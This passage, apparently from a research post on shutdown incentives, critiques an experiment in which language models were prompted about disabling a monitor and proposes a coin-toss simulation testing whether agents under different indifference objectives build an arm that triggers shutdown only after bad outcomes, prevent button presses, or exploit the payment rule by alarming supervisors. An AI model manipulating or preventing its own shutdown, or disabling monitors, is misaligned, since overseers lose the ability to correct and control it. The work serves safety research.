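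The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid experiments. The prompt told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Because the prompt described the desired behavior, the test mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. Hudson did not train any language model on the transformed goal.

None of these experiments had a random payoff that an agent could link to its shutdown. The agents could change how likely a signal was to arrive, but could not make it arrive only when they were unlucky.

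### The missing test

A small simulation would be enough to test for this. Thorstad describes an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent a press. These actions change how often the button is pressed, so the test also needs an action that changes when it is pressed.

In each episode, a coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, shutting down is worth 4, and supervisors press 10 per cent of the time at random. Before the toss, the agent chooses one of five actions:

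- leave the button alone
- spend 1 on an arm that presses after tails
- spend 1 on an arm that presses when an unrelated coin lands tails
- spend 1 on preventing every press
- spend 0.1 on a safeguard that raises the value of shutting down to 6.

Both arms lead to a press 55 per cent of the time, so an agent that simply wanted to be shut down would have no reason to prefer either. These are the scores that each objective predicts:

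| Objective | Leave it | Arm on payoff coin | Arm on unrelated coin | Prevent presses | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 4.9 | 6.25 | 4 | 4 | 5.01 |
| Conditional (2015 compensation) | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Outcome by outcome | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Intervening (causal indifference) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10.9 |
| Hudson's, with a bonus of 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.9 |

If training finds the best action, the agents with the plain mixture and the conditional objective will build the arm on the payoff coin. The agent with the intervening objective will buy the safeguard, and the remaining two agents will leave the button alone. To distinguish the plain mixture from the conditional objective, researchers could make shutting down worth 0. The arm would then score 4.05 under the mixture, less than the 4.5 for leaving the button alone, but still 9 under the conditional objective.

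Experimenters could also make the arm unreliable. Under the conditional objective, the arm is worth building once it works on more than a third of the tosses that land tails. It is never worth building under the outcome-by-outcome objective, the intervening objective or Hudson's objective. A general tendency to press buttons would not easily explain a sharp change in behavior at one third.

Researchers could train agents on these objectives in a simulator. For the conditional objective, they would reward the agent after a press with the average reward it receives when it takes the same action and there is no press. For the outcome-by-outcome objective, they would base the reward after a press on the coin's actual result. For the intervening objective, they would hold the button up in some randomly chosen episodes and down in others. Holtman's open-source simulator might be a starting point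 for calculating the ideal behavior.

An agent that doesn't build the arm may still have an incentive to build it. In Hudson's grid, agents with a large reward for shutdown could have gained by stepping back onto the tile until the signal came, but none learned to do so. Researchers should therefore make every agent try each action many times before judging what it prefers.

A version for language models would need a prompt that gives the payment rule but no instructions about the button. Researchers could also train a model with the arm and then replace the arm with another device, such as a message that alarms the supervisors only after tails. The model would send the message if it had learned to exploit the payment rule, but not if it had only learned to build arms.
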